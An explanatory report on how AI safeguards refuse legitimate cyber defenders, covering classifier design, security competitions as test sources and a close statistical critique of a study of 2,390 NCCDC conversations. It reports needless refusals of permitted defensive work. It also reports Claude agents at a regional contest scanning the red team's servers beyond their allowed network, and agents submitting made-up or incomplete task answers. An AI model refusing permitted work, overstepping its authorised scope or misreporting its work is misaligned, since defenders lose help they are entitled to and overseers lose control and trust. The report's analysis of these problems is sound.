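# Testing AI help for cyber defenders and telling needless refusal from justified caution

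## Why AI models refuse people who defend networks

Developers train large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests from people who would use them to break into computers. But people who protect computers ask about the same things as attackers, such as malicious software, security holes and stolen passwords, so the models refuse some defenders too.

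Practitioners have complained about these refusals. In *The safety penalty*, published on the blog of Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams during an incident. Researchers have begun to measure the problem, including Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), whose *Defensive Refusal Bias* uses 2,390 conversations from a US student competition in network defence. Researchers who measure it have to distinguish refusals that protect nobody from those that are reasonable on the information available but happen to affect an honest person, and the two look alike from outside.

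### The defender's work and the attacker's words

Security people call a network's defenders the blue team. The red team attacks the same network, with the owner's permission, to test it.

A blue team spends much of its day on logs, the records that computers keep of who signed in, which programs ran and which machines exchanged data. Nearly all of these entries are irrelevant, but a model can pick out an unusual sign-in, such as one at four in the morning from a country where the firm has no staff. It can also explain an obscure error code in plain language. When a suspicious file turns up, somebody has to take it apart to learn which files it changes, which outside address it contacts and what traces to look for on other machines. This is slow work even for specialists, and a model that can explain the code piece by piece saves hours. The team also does the duller work of closing security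 holes by installing updates, switching off unneeded services and tightening firewall settings (known as hardening), and a model can write most of the configuration.

When an intruder is already inside the network, the team must work out how the intruder got in, cut off the affected machines and remove anything left behind, usually with too few people and with managers asking for updates. A model can build a timeline from the logs or draft the clean-up commands.

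Apart from reading logs, much of defenders' work resembles attack. According to *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), defenders routinely study exploits (techniques that take advantage of a security hole) to judge how far the damage could spread, scan their own networks for weaknesses, and take apart attackers' tools so they can recognise them next time.

A defender's question can be worded exactly like an attacker's. For example, an analyst might delete a malicious program from a laptop, restart the machine, find the program running again, and ask a model how this malware survives a reboot. The general answer is widely known. Operating systems keep lists of programs to start automatically, such as printer software and chat apps, and malware often adds itself to one of those lists. The analyst needs to know which list so they can remove the entry, but the same explanation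 would show someone writing malware where to add one. Campbell and colleagues use almost the same example, "how does this persistence mechanism work?", where "persistence" means malware's ability to stay on a machine.

A request like this is dual-use, meaning its answer could help a defender or an attacker. Such requests can be hard to classify. Anthropic has published a list of what the filters around its model Claude Fable 5 should and should not block, in four categories from prohibited to benign. Persistence is in the second most dangerous category, high-risk dual use, which the company expects to block. Malware reverse engineering and incident response are in the benign category, which it does not intend to block. The analyst's question fits both categories. Presumably the persistence entry covers planting a persistent program and the benign entries cover removing one, but a question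 of eight or nine words may not show which the user means.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives an even shorter example, "find vulnerabilities in my code". Someone could make this request in order to fix the code or to break into a system that runs it, and the word "my" is not proof that they own the code.

### Two places where a refusal can arise

The model itself may refuse because of its training. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes current practice. Developers usually start from a detailed written policy, assemble examples that follow from it, some by hand and some with the help of other models, and train the system to refuse or flag what the policy forbids. The dividing line the model learns is a tendency, so nobody can inspect the model and find a specific rule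 against questions about persistence, for example. The tendency can also spread to requests that the policy's writers never meant to cover.

The other source of refusals is a safety classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and can block them, whatever the main model would have done. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, describes one that works in two stages. First, a probe, which is a detector attached to the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A second language model, trained only for this task, then examines the conversation, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block. After a block, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most of the company's interfaces. A blocked defender may therefore still get a reply from a weaker model,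 and a test that searches replies for phrases such as "I can't help with that" could record the exchange as a success.

OpenAI also uses both layers. In February 2026 it said that it trained its models to refuse clearly malicious requests and ran automated monitors for suspicious activity, and it warned that these safeguards might affect security professionals while it adjusted them. For its later model GPT-5.5, OpenAI offered vetted defenders fewer classifier-based refusals in malware analysis and several other tasks, which suggests that the classifiers had been blocking such work.

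Testing a model without the filters that surround it in the finished product measures only the model's own refusals. The Fable 5.1 system card reports one such test. Before release, Anthropic gave the underlying model 61 malicious prompts and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as requests to run network reconnaissance tools or check a website for vulnerabilities. Each prompt ran ten times in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The model refused 90.3% of the malicious attempts and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones. Because the test left out the filters, defenders may meet more refusals in the finished product than these results show.

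But those runs left out the public version's extra safeguards, and testing a model without them can understate how often the product refuses both defenders and attackers. In a separate measurement on real traffic, Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked more defensive coding work than those of two sister models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, though considerably less than Fable 5's had. Anthropic says the classifiers will continue to block some benign uses. In the runs without the extra safeguards, the model complied with nearly a tenth of the malicious attempts. The classifiers would probably have caught many of these, since they got the maximum score on Anthropic's own test of harmful cyber requests.

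Some of these blocks are deliberate. Anthropic blocks a band of requests that it would prefer to allow, many of them benign, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this band the "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The margin affects even work that Anthropic's published list classes as benign, such as malware reverse engineering. Security professionals can get looser limits by having their identity checked through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. In its October 2026 guide to the program, Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis for everyone else. It says even approved members may meet "model refusals and classifier blocks" on permitted work.

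### Four outcomes, and tests that count only two

Whichever layer acts, a request is either permitted or harmful, and the user either gets help or does not. That gives four outcomes.

| | The user gets help | The user is refused |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted request | A defender gets an answer | Needless refusal, or justified caution |
| Harmful request | Harmful compliance: an attacker gets an answer | An attacker gets nothing |

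Many safety tests contain only harmful requests. Campbell and colleagues name HarmBench, a well-known collection of such requests, among the tests that treat every refusal as a good result. A program that refused every message would score 100% on the 61 malicious prompts in the Claude Code test and zero on the 61 permitted ones. The best of the four Claude models in Anthropic's comparison scored 90.7% on the malicious prompts, so a test with only those prompts would rank the program as safer than all four.

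Real models show a milder version of the same thing. Of the four, Opus 5 refused the smallest share of malicious prompts, 83.6%, and helped with the largest share of permitted ones, 99.7%. Scores on the permitted prompts were close (the lowest was 96.9%), so the ranking there is weak evidence. A bigger worry is that a developer who tunes a model on a test of harmful requests alone can raise its score with every additional refusal. Turning away honest users doesn't lower the score, because the test includes none of their requests. A test made up only of permitted requests has the opposite fault, because a model that helps anybody with anything would get the top score.

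### What the model could have known

Using the table requires knowing which row a request belongs in. The person who built the test may know, having written the prompts or collected them from people whose purpose was clear. The model receives only the text, without a badge, contract or office to show who the user is. Linder and colleagues conclude that a user's true intent generally can't be reliably deduced from the request, since anyone with bad intentions has reason to hide them. They also point out that refusal systems stop benign defensive work and let disguised attacks through.

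The model is missing information about the user's authorisation as well as their intent. OpenAI defines cyber abuse to include dual-use activity "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". Under that definition, a tester who scans a client's server on the last day of a contract is doing authorised work, but repeating the same scan a day later may be abuse. A user can claim authorisation by adding "I'm on the blue team", but so can an intruder.

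This is why the top right cell of the table holds two entries. A needless refusal is one where the model withholds an answer it should have given, or removes the useful parts, for instance by replying with general advice to consult a professional. Justified caution is a refusal, a limit or a question back to the user that is reasonable given the harm at stake and what the model could know, even if the user turns out to be honest. Both disappoint a legitimate user, but caution is justified only if a careful reader with only the same text would have had good grounds to hold back.

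Refusing the analyst with the infected laptop is needless, because the malware is already running, its author already knows the answer, and a newcomer would learn only what any introductory textbook explains. The case is different when a user asks for a working attack on a power station's controllers and says that the operator has ordered a test. That may well be true, since people do this for a living, but nothing in the message can confirm it, and if it is false the damage could be severe. Anthropic puts security assessments of industrial control systems in its high-risk category and expects to block them until it can better restrict access to "known good actors". Refusing is defensible here, even though an honest tester loses time. Instead of refusing outright, the model could also explain how to protect such controllers and leave out the attack.

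The harm an answer could do depends partly on what it adds to what people can already find. Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a security hole that became public in December 2021, as an example in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. A model tricked into revealing the hole at that time would have given attackers something no other tool could provide. Every scanner now detects it, so the same output would give attackers no new capability. A refusal that was reasonable when a hole was new may therefore be needless a few years later.

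A refusal isn't necessarily needless because the user is honest, or justified because the request contains alarming words. The judgment also depends on what information the model was given. If the analyst has pasted in the log entries and the name of the file that keeps coming back, a refusal that ignores them is hard to defend as caution.

The safety margin is hard to classify under these definitions. When Fable 5 came out, CyberScoop quoted its developer as conceding that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and would sometimes stop benign requests. If the classifier blocks a question about installing a routine update, the refusal is needless, because the text alone is enough to show that the request is benign. The company may still have a sound reason to accept some of these errors while its classifiers remain imprecise. That would justify its choice of threshold, but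 the individual refusal would still be needless.

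## How security competitions supply test cases

To count needless refusals, testers need requests whose purpose they already know. Companies rarely publish what their security staff ask chatbots during an intrusion. Security competitions are easier to use because the organisers decide beforehand who may attack what, and they record what happens.

### Three contest formats and their records

In a capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, players usually work through a set of separate puzzles. Solving a puzzle reveals a secret string, the flag, which players submit for points. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, describe a puzzle from HKCert, a contest in Hong Kong. The player receives the source code of a website that asks for a password and a one-time code. One file reveals a username and password, and the one-time code check has a bug. A player who notices both can log in and collect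 the flag. After the contest, the organisers have the puzzle's files, the correct answer and the time each team needed, and players often publish their solutions.

In other contests, teams attack and defend at the same time. Every team runs the same set of flawed programs, repairs its own copies and breaks into everyone else's. According to Shellphish's *The 2026 iCTF Competition*, the iCTF, which started in 2001, traditionally worked this way, though its newer editions use puzzles. Attack-and-defence contests log which team stole whose flag and whose programs stayed up. They are awkward to use for testing refusals because a player who asks how a flaw works may want to repair it, use it on a rival's machine, or both. The tester can't tell which from knowing who asked.

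Collegiate defence competitions are much closer to ordinary defensive work. In the American series, CCDC (the national final is NCCDC), student teams take over an invented company's network and keep it running while professionals attack it. Each team of eight starts from the same configuration, typically an even mix of Linux and Windows machines, according to Stanford Applied Cyber's *Cyber Defense*. More than 200 colleges took part in the 2025 season, according to *University of California, Irvine wins Alamo Cup* (2025), a news release from the University of Texas at San Antonio, which hosts the final. Ten teams reached the final, where they defended a fictional biotechnology firm while answering its customers.

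Under NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025), the rulebook for the 2026 season, teams earn points by keeping services running and completing business tasks assigned during the event, and lose points when the red team gets in. The northeastern regional gave uptime and business tasks equal weight in 2026 and let the red team deduct up to half of a team's possible points, according to NECCDL's *2026 Season Regional Blue Team Packet* (2026). A team can recover some of those points with an incident report that covers the timeline, the addresses involved, the damage and a plan for repairs. A vague report earns nothing, and in the northeast a team could lose more points for a very poor one.

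A single break-in can leave three pieces of evidence that a researcher can check against each other: the red team's claim, a gap in the uptime record and the defenders' report. The researcher would need the organisers' help to get the defenders' reports, because the national rules require teams to leave them in the competition area.

Some contests now also produce a record of the questions players ask an AI model. The 2,390 conversations that Campbell and colleagues studied come from NCCDC. In *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals*, Qweary (2026), a member of the red team, recounts that Anthropic gave each student team $100 of Claude usage at the western regional in March 2026 and logged the sponsored accounts of both defenders and attackers.

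Whether players can consult an AI model depends on the contest. The 2026 national rules on conduct, internet use and permitted materials don't mention AI. They allow only online resources that are free and open to every team, which seems to exclude a paid chatbot subscription, and they forbid team-written tools that call outside cloud services. Regional organisers can vary the rules, however, and a sponsor that gives every team an account at least keeps the contest fair.

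CTF organisers differ on whether to allow AI. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* bans language models, partly because beginners lose the motivation to learn when their peers solve a puzzle with one prompt. UMassCTF set up an "Old Fashioned" division in 2026 in response to teams that send autonomous AI agents. *When AI Enters the Arena* (Dunbar, 2026) describes a campus contest for 20 students at Syracuse University that allowed ChatGPT and Claude. A contest that bans AI leaves no questions to collect as test cases, while one full of agents leaves mostly the agents' instructions and commands, which may read quite differently from a person's questions.

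### From the event to a benchmark

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. One well-documented example is Cybench, which Stanford University researchers built from contest puzzles.

Zhang and colleagues took 40 tasks from four professional-level contests: HackTheBox's Cyber Apocalypse, SekaiCTF, Glacier and HKCert. Earlier collections had used contests for high-school and university students. The researchers chose recent tasks, from 2022 to 2024, because a model may have read the solutions to older ones during training. Nearly half of the tasks came out after December 2023, when the training data of seven of the eight tested models ended.

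The researchers then rebuilt the tasks for AI agents. The agent works in a sealed-off software environment with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools, and attacks a target in a separate environment. In the Hong Kong puzzle, the agent gets a copy of the website's files, but that copy contains a dummy flag. The real flag is only on the running target, so the agent has to break in to get it.

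Many contest tasks no longer run or cannot be solved as published. The Stanford team therefore wrote a solution script for every task and added a check that each target server responds. An automated system reruns the scripts to confirm that the tasks still work.

The researchers labeled each puzzle's difficulty with the time that the fastest human team needed in the original contest, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. This is a better label than an expert's guess, although it depends on who entered the contest and which puzzles they tried first.

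The flag makes scoring simple. An agent that submits the right string gets 1, and any other agent gets 0. To give partial credit, the researchers also split each task into smaller questions, such as which file contains the account credentials. In one run of the Hong Kong puzzle, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly, including the last, which asks for the flag.

The same steps work for a defensive contest. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) adapts the first version of Boss of the SOC, a contest by the log-search company Splunk. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is where a company's analysts watch for intrusions.) Splunk had published the logs, questions and answers, which concern a defaced website and a ransomware infection at the fictional Wayne Enterprises. The researchers dropped a warm-up question and kept the other 31, worth 10,300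 points. They gave the agents tools for searching the logs and a few outside look-up services, and filtered web searches to keep out published solutions. They kept the contest's hints, which appear after a wrong answer and reduce the score. For 23 of the questions, the agent starts with the answers to earlier ones, so the benchmark is easier than investigating from scratch.

Campbell and colleagues had conversations instead of puzzles, so they had nothing to rebuild. They used exchanges of one question and one reply, and sorted them by keyword into eight kinds of work, such as malware analysis and log analysis. A question that matched several kinds went to whichever came first on their list, so one about ransomware traces in a log would count as malware analysis. They also used keyword rules to mark questions that contained any of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit", and questions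 that mentioned the contest or some other authorisation.

These cases need no answer key because the outcome is whether the model refused, but they do require a judgment that the model should have helped. Campbell and colleagues made that judgment for the whole collection at once, counting every question as legitimate because it came from a sanctioned defensive contest. This method labels thousands of requests with little effort, but the labels are all correct only if everything asked at the event deserved an answer.

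### Cybench's ceiling and the live contests

In 2024, the best agents on Cybench working without the smaller questions as a guide could solve only tasks that the fastest human team had finished in 11 minutes or less. By April 2026, the benchmark was too easy to measure further progress. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, reports that the model solved all 35 tasks it was tested on in each of ten attempts. Anthropic left out the other five tasks because of limits in its infrastructure. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, also scored 100%.

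Anthropic concluded that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative" about its strongest models. It also found that its grading had marked some successful submissions as wrong, even though each task has one right answer, so its corrected scores may differ from those it published earlier. The company has since put more weight on tests that use real software. CyberGym, for example, asks an agent to reproduce 1,507 known flaws in open-source programs, and Mythos Preview scored 83%.

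Evaluators can also get fresh tasks by entering a contest while it is running. In *Claude Does Cyber Competitions* (August 2025), Anthropic reported on seven contests it entered that year. The puzzles were new, so the model could not have seen the answers, and Anthropic could compare the model's results with those of human entrants.

| Contest in 2025 | Format | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|
| Western CCDC qualifier, February | Defence | 10th of 28 teams |
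| PicoCTF, March | Puzzles for high-school students | 297th of 10,460 teams; 32 of 41 solved |
| HackTheBox AI vs Human, March | Puzzles | 30th of 161 teams; 19 of 20 solved |
| Western CCDC regional, March | Defence | 6th of 9 teams |
| PlaidCTF, April | Expert puzzles | None solved |
| DEF CON CTF qualifier, April | Expert puzzles | None solved |
| Airbnb, June | Puzzles for technology companies | 39th of about 180 teams; 15 of 30 solved |

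The placings are hard to read as measures of ability. At HackTheBox, the researcher in charge was moving house and started Claude 32 minutes late. If it had started on time, it would have placed 22nd overall and first among the eight AI teams instead of fourth. At the Airbnb contest, it solved 13 puzzles in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, but then solved only two more in two days.

The defence contests also had problems. In the February qualifier, staff accidentally gave Claude an outdated version of its tool for running commands, and the red team attacked Claude less aggressively than it attacked the students. In the March regional, Claude had better tools and didn't have to defend physical equipment such as security cameras. But it never got into one server, which showed every visitor an animated aquarium drawn in text. The animation filled Claude's working memory, and each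 new copy that took over lost track of the login.

Anthropic entered again in 2026. By Qweary's account, its team of 30 to 40 Claude agents came fifth of nine at the western regional in March. The team kept fewer services running than most of the student teams. It answered a very large number of business tasks, but the organisers judged more than half of the answers incomplete, made up or nonsensical. It again skipped tasks that needed physical hardware, including a control panel for a simulated hydroelectric plant.

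Up to 32 agents, working with little human help, came seventh of 11 at the national final in April, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a New York Times reprint. The national rules exclude exhibition teams from the official ranking, so that placing is probably best read as a comparison of scores.

Other contests are only for AI systems. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, seven teams' systems had 143 hours to examine 53 software projects, according to Georgia Tech, whose team won. The systems had to find flaws, write repairs and decide which alarms were real. Researchers can test the repairs from such a contest, but it produces hardly any requests from human defenders.

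### Whether a model can do the work and whether it will

Most of these results concern ability. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks for hacking agents, including Cybench, measure how well an agent performs but do not address when it should refuse. On Cybench, a refusal and a failed attempt both score zero.

Kassianik and colleagues recorded refusals separately. When they ran 39 Cybench tasks three times each, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs before using any tools and scored zero. On the Boss of the SOC questions, the same model earned 88.4% of the points and refused in 5 of 93 runs. According to their joint system card (Anthropic, 2026), Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards that block some cyber work. Since the earlier Mythos Preview had already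 solved every task that Anthropic tried, Fable 5's zero is evidence about its safeguards and almost none about its skill.

Another model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 106 of its 117 Cybench runs and scored 9.4%. It scored 87.2% in a later round, after the researchers' account had passed the first tier of OpenAI's verification. Kassianik and colleagues don't credit the verification for the rise, because the date had changed and the provider's systems may have changed too. Sol's score on Boss of the SOC fell from 91.4% to 78.8% between the two rounds, although it had refused nothing there in the first. Fewer refusals can't explain that fall, so something else probably changed.

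Jones and colleagues combine ability and willingness in one number, which they call utility:

U = P × (1 − R)

The score is P × (1 − R), where P is the share of tasks the model solves on plainly fake websites on the tester's own computer, and R is the share it refuses when the same fake pages appear under a real organisation's web address, in a field such as health care or government. A model therefore scores low if it refuses most tasks or can't do the work. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85% of the tasks and scored 13%. Nemotron Super 120B, an openly available model, refused only 3% but solved so few that it scored 2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 74%.

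A model with a high utility score may still be risky. Jones and colleagues attribute Gemini's lead to a general readiness to help with attacks, which also makes the model riskier. A model also loses points for refusing to attack what looks like a hospital's real website, even though that caution may be justified.

Recent benchmarks of defensive work mostly test ability. Anand (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, gave five models system logs from more than 50 scenarios and set them four tasks, from sorting alerts to finding what keeps malware on a machine. Some of the logged activity is benign, so the test can also show whether a model mistakes harmless activity for attacks. *SecRespond* (2026) has agents examine a compromised system and write an incident report, much as a CCDC team does, and scores them against a list of checkpoints.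 *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) combines alert triage with longer investigations of malware and phishing, and *SecLog-Bench* (2026) covers reasoning about logs.

A researcher could get a refusal rate from any of these by recording refusals separately. But log analysis may produce few refusals. Campbell and colleagues found none on the log-analysis questions from NCCDC.

### What contest cases leave out

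A contest player has permission to do whatever the rules allow, so a tester can easily label the player's requests. The same requests from a stranger outside a contest would carry no such permission. A player's permission also has limits. The national rules let students examine their own systems but disqualify any team that attacks a system outside its assigned network. At the western regional, according to Qweary, Anthropic's AI defenders began scanning and probing the red team's servers, and the organisers had to intervene. A tester who labelled that team's activity legitimate because it took place at a sanctioned contest would have been wrong about the scanning.

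Contest networks are isolated, so a harmful answer does no damage beyond lost points. The harm a mistake could do varies widely across real requests, and contest cases capture little of that variation. *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (Qweary, 2026) reports that models repeatedly refused to help the red team with a simulated water-treatment plant at the 2026 national final. The event permitted the work and no real water was at risk, but a model can hardly check that, so some of these refusals may be justified caution. A benchmark that counted them all as needless would reward developers for removing caution they may want to keep.

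The players are students, and the national rules require nearly all of them to study full time and allow at most two graduate students on a team. The captain of the 2025 winning team said that some members had done nothing in cybersecurity before that season. Beginners in a hurry may ask more basic questions than professionals and explain less about their work. An experienced analyst might paste in more evidence, or might ask bluntly for something that sounds more harmful, so it isn't obvious which group a model would refuse more often.

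CTFs lean heavily towards attack. Forensics, which means working out from traces what happened on a machine, is the Cybench category closest to a blue team's daily work, out of six. Defenders take programs apart too, but most of the puzzles reward breaking in. Fable 5's Cybench result alone would make the model look useless to defenders, but its score on the log investigation contradicts that.

When a contest becomes a benchmark, models may already have seen its published solutions in training. Kassianik and colleagues tested for this by asking models the Boss of the SOC questions without giving them the logs. GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Sol 50.5%, Claude Opus 4.8 50.0% and Fable 5 14.6%. When the researchers supplied the answers to earlier questions, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 77.2%. Some answers may be guessable, but the gaps between models suggest that several had seen the material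 in training. This inflates ability scores, and it might also distort a test of willingness if a model helps more readily with a puzzle it recognises than with an unfamiliar request. New contests avoid the problem until their solutions appear online.

Test cases from competitions also include no malicious users, since even the red team has permission to attack. To test whether a model refuses to help attackers, the tester has to add harmful requests from other sources, ideally ones that closely match the permitted requests in subject and wording.

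## What 2,390 conversations from a defence competition showed

Campbell and colleagues studied questions from students defending a live network at NCCDC, so their data show what people ask a model during an intrusion. Alex Levinson, a co-author, is also a leader of the red team that attacks the students. In the article that The Star reprinted, he said the red team is supposed to bring custom malware that the students have never seen. A student who finds such a file can't look it up by name, so it makes sense to ask a model to explain it.

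The study appeared in March 2026, but the three models it covers date from 2024. One was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Developers have since released many newer models with different safeguards, so the refusal rates are out of date. The study's explanations for the refusals could still apply to newer models, if the data support them.

| Conversations | Share the models refused |
|---|---|
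| All | 12.2% |
| Strictest, middle and most permissive model | 19.5%, 10.2%, 6.6% |
| With and without attack vocabulary | 30.5%, 11.2% |
| With and without an authorisation claim | 21.8%, 11.6% |
| With both attack vocabulary and a claim | 50% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | None |

All these rates are probably somewhat too high, because the phrase-matching program that counted refusals found more than human readers did in a sample of the same replies.

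### What the number 2,390 counts

The total could mean that students asked 2,390 questions and each went to one model. It could also mean that a smaller set of questions went to all three models and the authors counted every reply. But 2,390 isn't divisible by three, which makes the second reading unlikely. The refusal rates contain another clue. If all three models had answered the same questions, the overall rate would be the plain average of their rates:

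(19.5% + 10.2% + 6.6%) ÷ 3 = 12.1%

The published rate is 12.2%, and rounding doesn't fully explain the gap. Even if all three rates were at the top of their rounding ranges, their average would be just under 12.15%. So the models probably answered different numbers of questions. The paper's appendix also describes one prompt as a competitor's query to Llama 3.3, which suggests that each question went to a single model. A few lost replies could also have made the numbers unequal, but one model per question is the simpler explanation.

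If that is right, the three models' refusal rates are not directly comparable. The strictest model refused about three times as often as the most permissive one, but it may have received harder questions. For instance, students might have preferred one model for malware and another for firewall rules. This could distort the other results too. If the strictest model received more of the questions with attack terms, part of the apparent effect of vocabulary would be a difference between models. Comparing questions with and without those terms within each model would separate the two effects.

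A final has ten teams of eight, so if all 2,390 questions came from a single year, each student asked about 30 on average. People repeat themselves, especially when an attacker keeps breaking the same server, and one student's habits could account for a good share of the questions containing a particular word. Standard statistical tests and the uncertainty ranges below treat every question as independent, so the ranges are probably too narrow.

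### The ratio of 2.72

In their abstract, Campbell and colleagues report that models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request with attack-related words in it as to refuse "semantically equivalent neutral requests". That figure is the refusal rate for questions containing at least one of 11 attack-related words (30.5%) divided by the rate for all the other questions in the collection (11.2%). Most readers of the abstract would wrongly assume that it compares pairs of questions that ask for the same thing, one with a word like "exploit" and one without.

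The published percentages are enough to work out roughly how many questions are in each group. Call the number with attack vocabulary n. Refusals in the two groups must add up to the total:

0.305 × n + 0.112 × (2,390 − n) = 0.122 × 2,390

This gives an n of about 124. The percentages are rounded, so the true number could be a little different, but it has to produce whole numbers of refusals. With 118 questions and 36 refusals, the rate is 30.5%. That leaves 255 refusals among the other 2,272 questions, which is 11.2%, and the ratio comes out at 2.72. (A group of 128 with 39 refusals fits too, and would change little in what follows.)

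With these counts, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 2.0 to 3.7, which is roughly the range of values consistent with the data. The difference is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, and the paper's description of it as statistically significant is correct. But the groups differ in more than vocabulary. A student who asks how a payload got past a filter wants something different from a student who asks how to open a port for the mail server, and a model might treat them differently even if neither used an attack word.

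The paper's sorting rules link a question's wording to its subject. "Exploit" is one of the 11 attack words and also one of the words that put a question into the vulnerability assessment category, where models refused 22.7% of questions. Comparing questions of the same kind with and without attack words would help separate the effect of wording from that of subject, and rewriting each question with a neutral synonym would be better still.

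The word list is also imprecise. It contains "shell", "dump", "pivot" and "payload", which all have innocent technical meanings. For example, a shell is the ordinary program for typing commands on a Linux machine, and a payload can be the data in any network message. The list does exclude PowerShell, a standard Windows tool. If models react to attack terms, harmless uses of the listed words would dilute the effect and make the ratio too low. The list also omits words such as "malware", "ransomware" and "password", so questions in the supposedly neutral group may contain plenty of alarming language.

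In the reconstructed counts, 255 of the 291 refusals (88%) came in reply to questions with none of the 11 words. If the models had refused the 118 questions with attack vocabulary at the same rate as the others, they would have refused about 13 of them instead of 36, removing 23 refusals, or 8% of the total. The listed words can therefore explain only a small part of the refusals, though they may be a strong signal where they occur. In a blog post about the study, Campbell describes vocabulary as the strongest signal in the data.

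### Authorisation claims and the rewording test

The abstract describes an authorisation claim as a user directly telling the model that they have authority to do the task. The rules for detecting these claims were much looser, and were based on six strong signals, such as "blue team", "NCCDC" and "authorized", and five weak ones: "our network", "our system", "pentest", "defender" and "competition". Someone who asks why "our system" keeps restarting isn't claiming permission to do anything. "Defender" is also the name of the antivirus program built into Windows, so a question about turning it back on may have counted as a claim of authority.

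Models refused 21.8% of the questions with one of these signals and 11.6% of the rest. This comparison has the same weakness as the one for vocabulary. Students may mention the competition mostly when they ask for something that sounds bad. If so, the request rather than the claim would explain the refusal.

Campbell and colleagues therefore tried changing only the claim. They had a language model rewrite prompts to remove phrases such as "blue team" while keeping the technical content and any attack terms, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The appendix presents this as evidence that attack vocabulary causes refusals. But the printed instruction was to keep the attack terms, so the result is evidence only about the effect of the claims.

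The counts can be worked out from the two percentages. The method used for vocabulary gives about 140 questions with a claim, and the only total near 140 that fits both percentages is 124, with 27 refusals before the rewording and 17 after it. The remaining questions would then have a refusal rate of 11.65%, on the border between 11.6% and 11.7%. So the test appears to depend on ten refusals that turned into answers.

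The result depends on which prompts the authors rewrote. Both the appendix and Campbell's blog post describe rewriting prompts that a model had refused. A set of refused prompts starts with a refusal rate of 100%, so the 21.8% must describe all 124 questions with a claim. Presumably the authors rewrote the 27 refused ones, ten of which then got an answer, and left the other 97 unchanged. If so, the rate could only fall or stay the same, because the models had no chance to refuse the questions they had already answered.

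A fall under those conditions could happen even if the rewording had no effect, because models don't always make the same decision twice. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, repeating each prompt five times at each of four temperatures. (Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words.) An AI judge labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. At any one temperature, between 5% and 24% of the prompts got more than one label across the five runs, depending on the model and the setting. This happened even at temperature zero, which is meant to remove the randomness. Some of the variation came from the judge's own inconsistency.

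If the models refused 63% of the time when asked the 27 refused questions again in the same words, repetition alone would leave 17 refusals (27 × 0.63), the published result. We can't tell from Larsen's figures whether 63% is realistic, because they come from plainly harmful prompts, most of which the models refused reliably, and a student's question about malware is probably more borderline. Larsen did find that decisions were least stable on borderline requests, so the chance of a different answer on a second try may be considerable.

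The researchers could settle this with little effort by sending the unchanged prompts again as a control alongside the reworded ones, several times each, and comparing the two refusal rates. Including the 97 questions that the models had answered would also show whether removing a claim sometimes causes a refusal. Even if the researchers did rewrite all 124 prompts, the evidence would be fairly weak. With two unrelated groups of that size, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as 27 refusals against 17 about one time in ten. A test that compares each prompt before and after the change could be more sensitive, but it requires knowing how many prompts went from refused to answered and how many went the other way.

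The rewriting also has to leave everything else unchanged. The paper's one printed example is a request for a password-guessing tool, and the rewriting changed its purpose from training a team to improving the user's own skills.

### Half of about ten prompts

Models refused 50% of questions that contained both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation. Campbell calls this the highest rate in the dataset and concludes that such claims amplify the effect of attack vocabulary.

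This figure must come from very few questions. If claims and attack words occurred independently, about six questions would contain both (118 × 124 ÷ 2,390). The number would be somewhat higher if students who mention the competition are more likely to use attack words. Ten questions with five refusals is a reasonable estimate.

For five refusals out of ten, the 95% interval runs from 19% to 81%, which includes 30.5%, the rate for all questions with attack vocabulary. If the true rate were 30.5%, a set of ten questions would produce five or more refusals about one time in six. The estimate of ten could be wrong, but even with twenty questions and the same 50% refusal rate, the interval would be 27% to 73%, which also includes 30.5%. The data are therefore compatible with a claim greatly increasing refusals and with it having no effect.

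Campbell also reports, without figures, that models seemed a little more willing to help when a student described damage that was already happening, but that this effect disappeared when an attack word or an authorisation claim was present. So few questions contained both a claim and an attack word that there can hardly be enough that also described an emergency to show what happens to the effect. It does sound plausible that a model would be readier to help someone clean up than to help someone plan.

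### Why hardening came out worst

Surprisingly, models refused system hardening more often than any other kind of work, including malware. They refused it 43.8% of the time, even though it is about the least aggressive thing a defender does.

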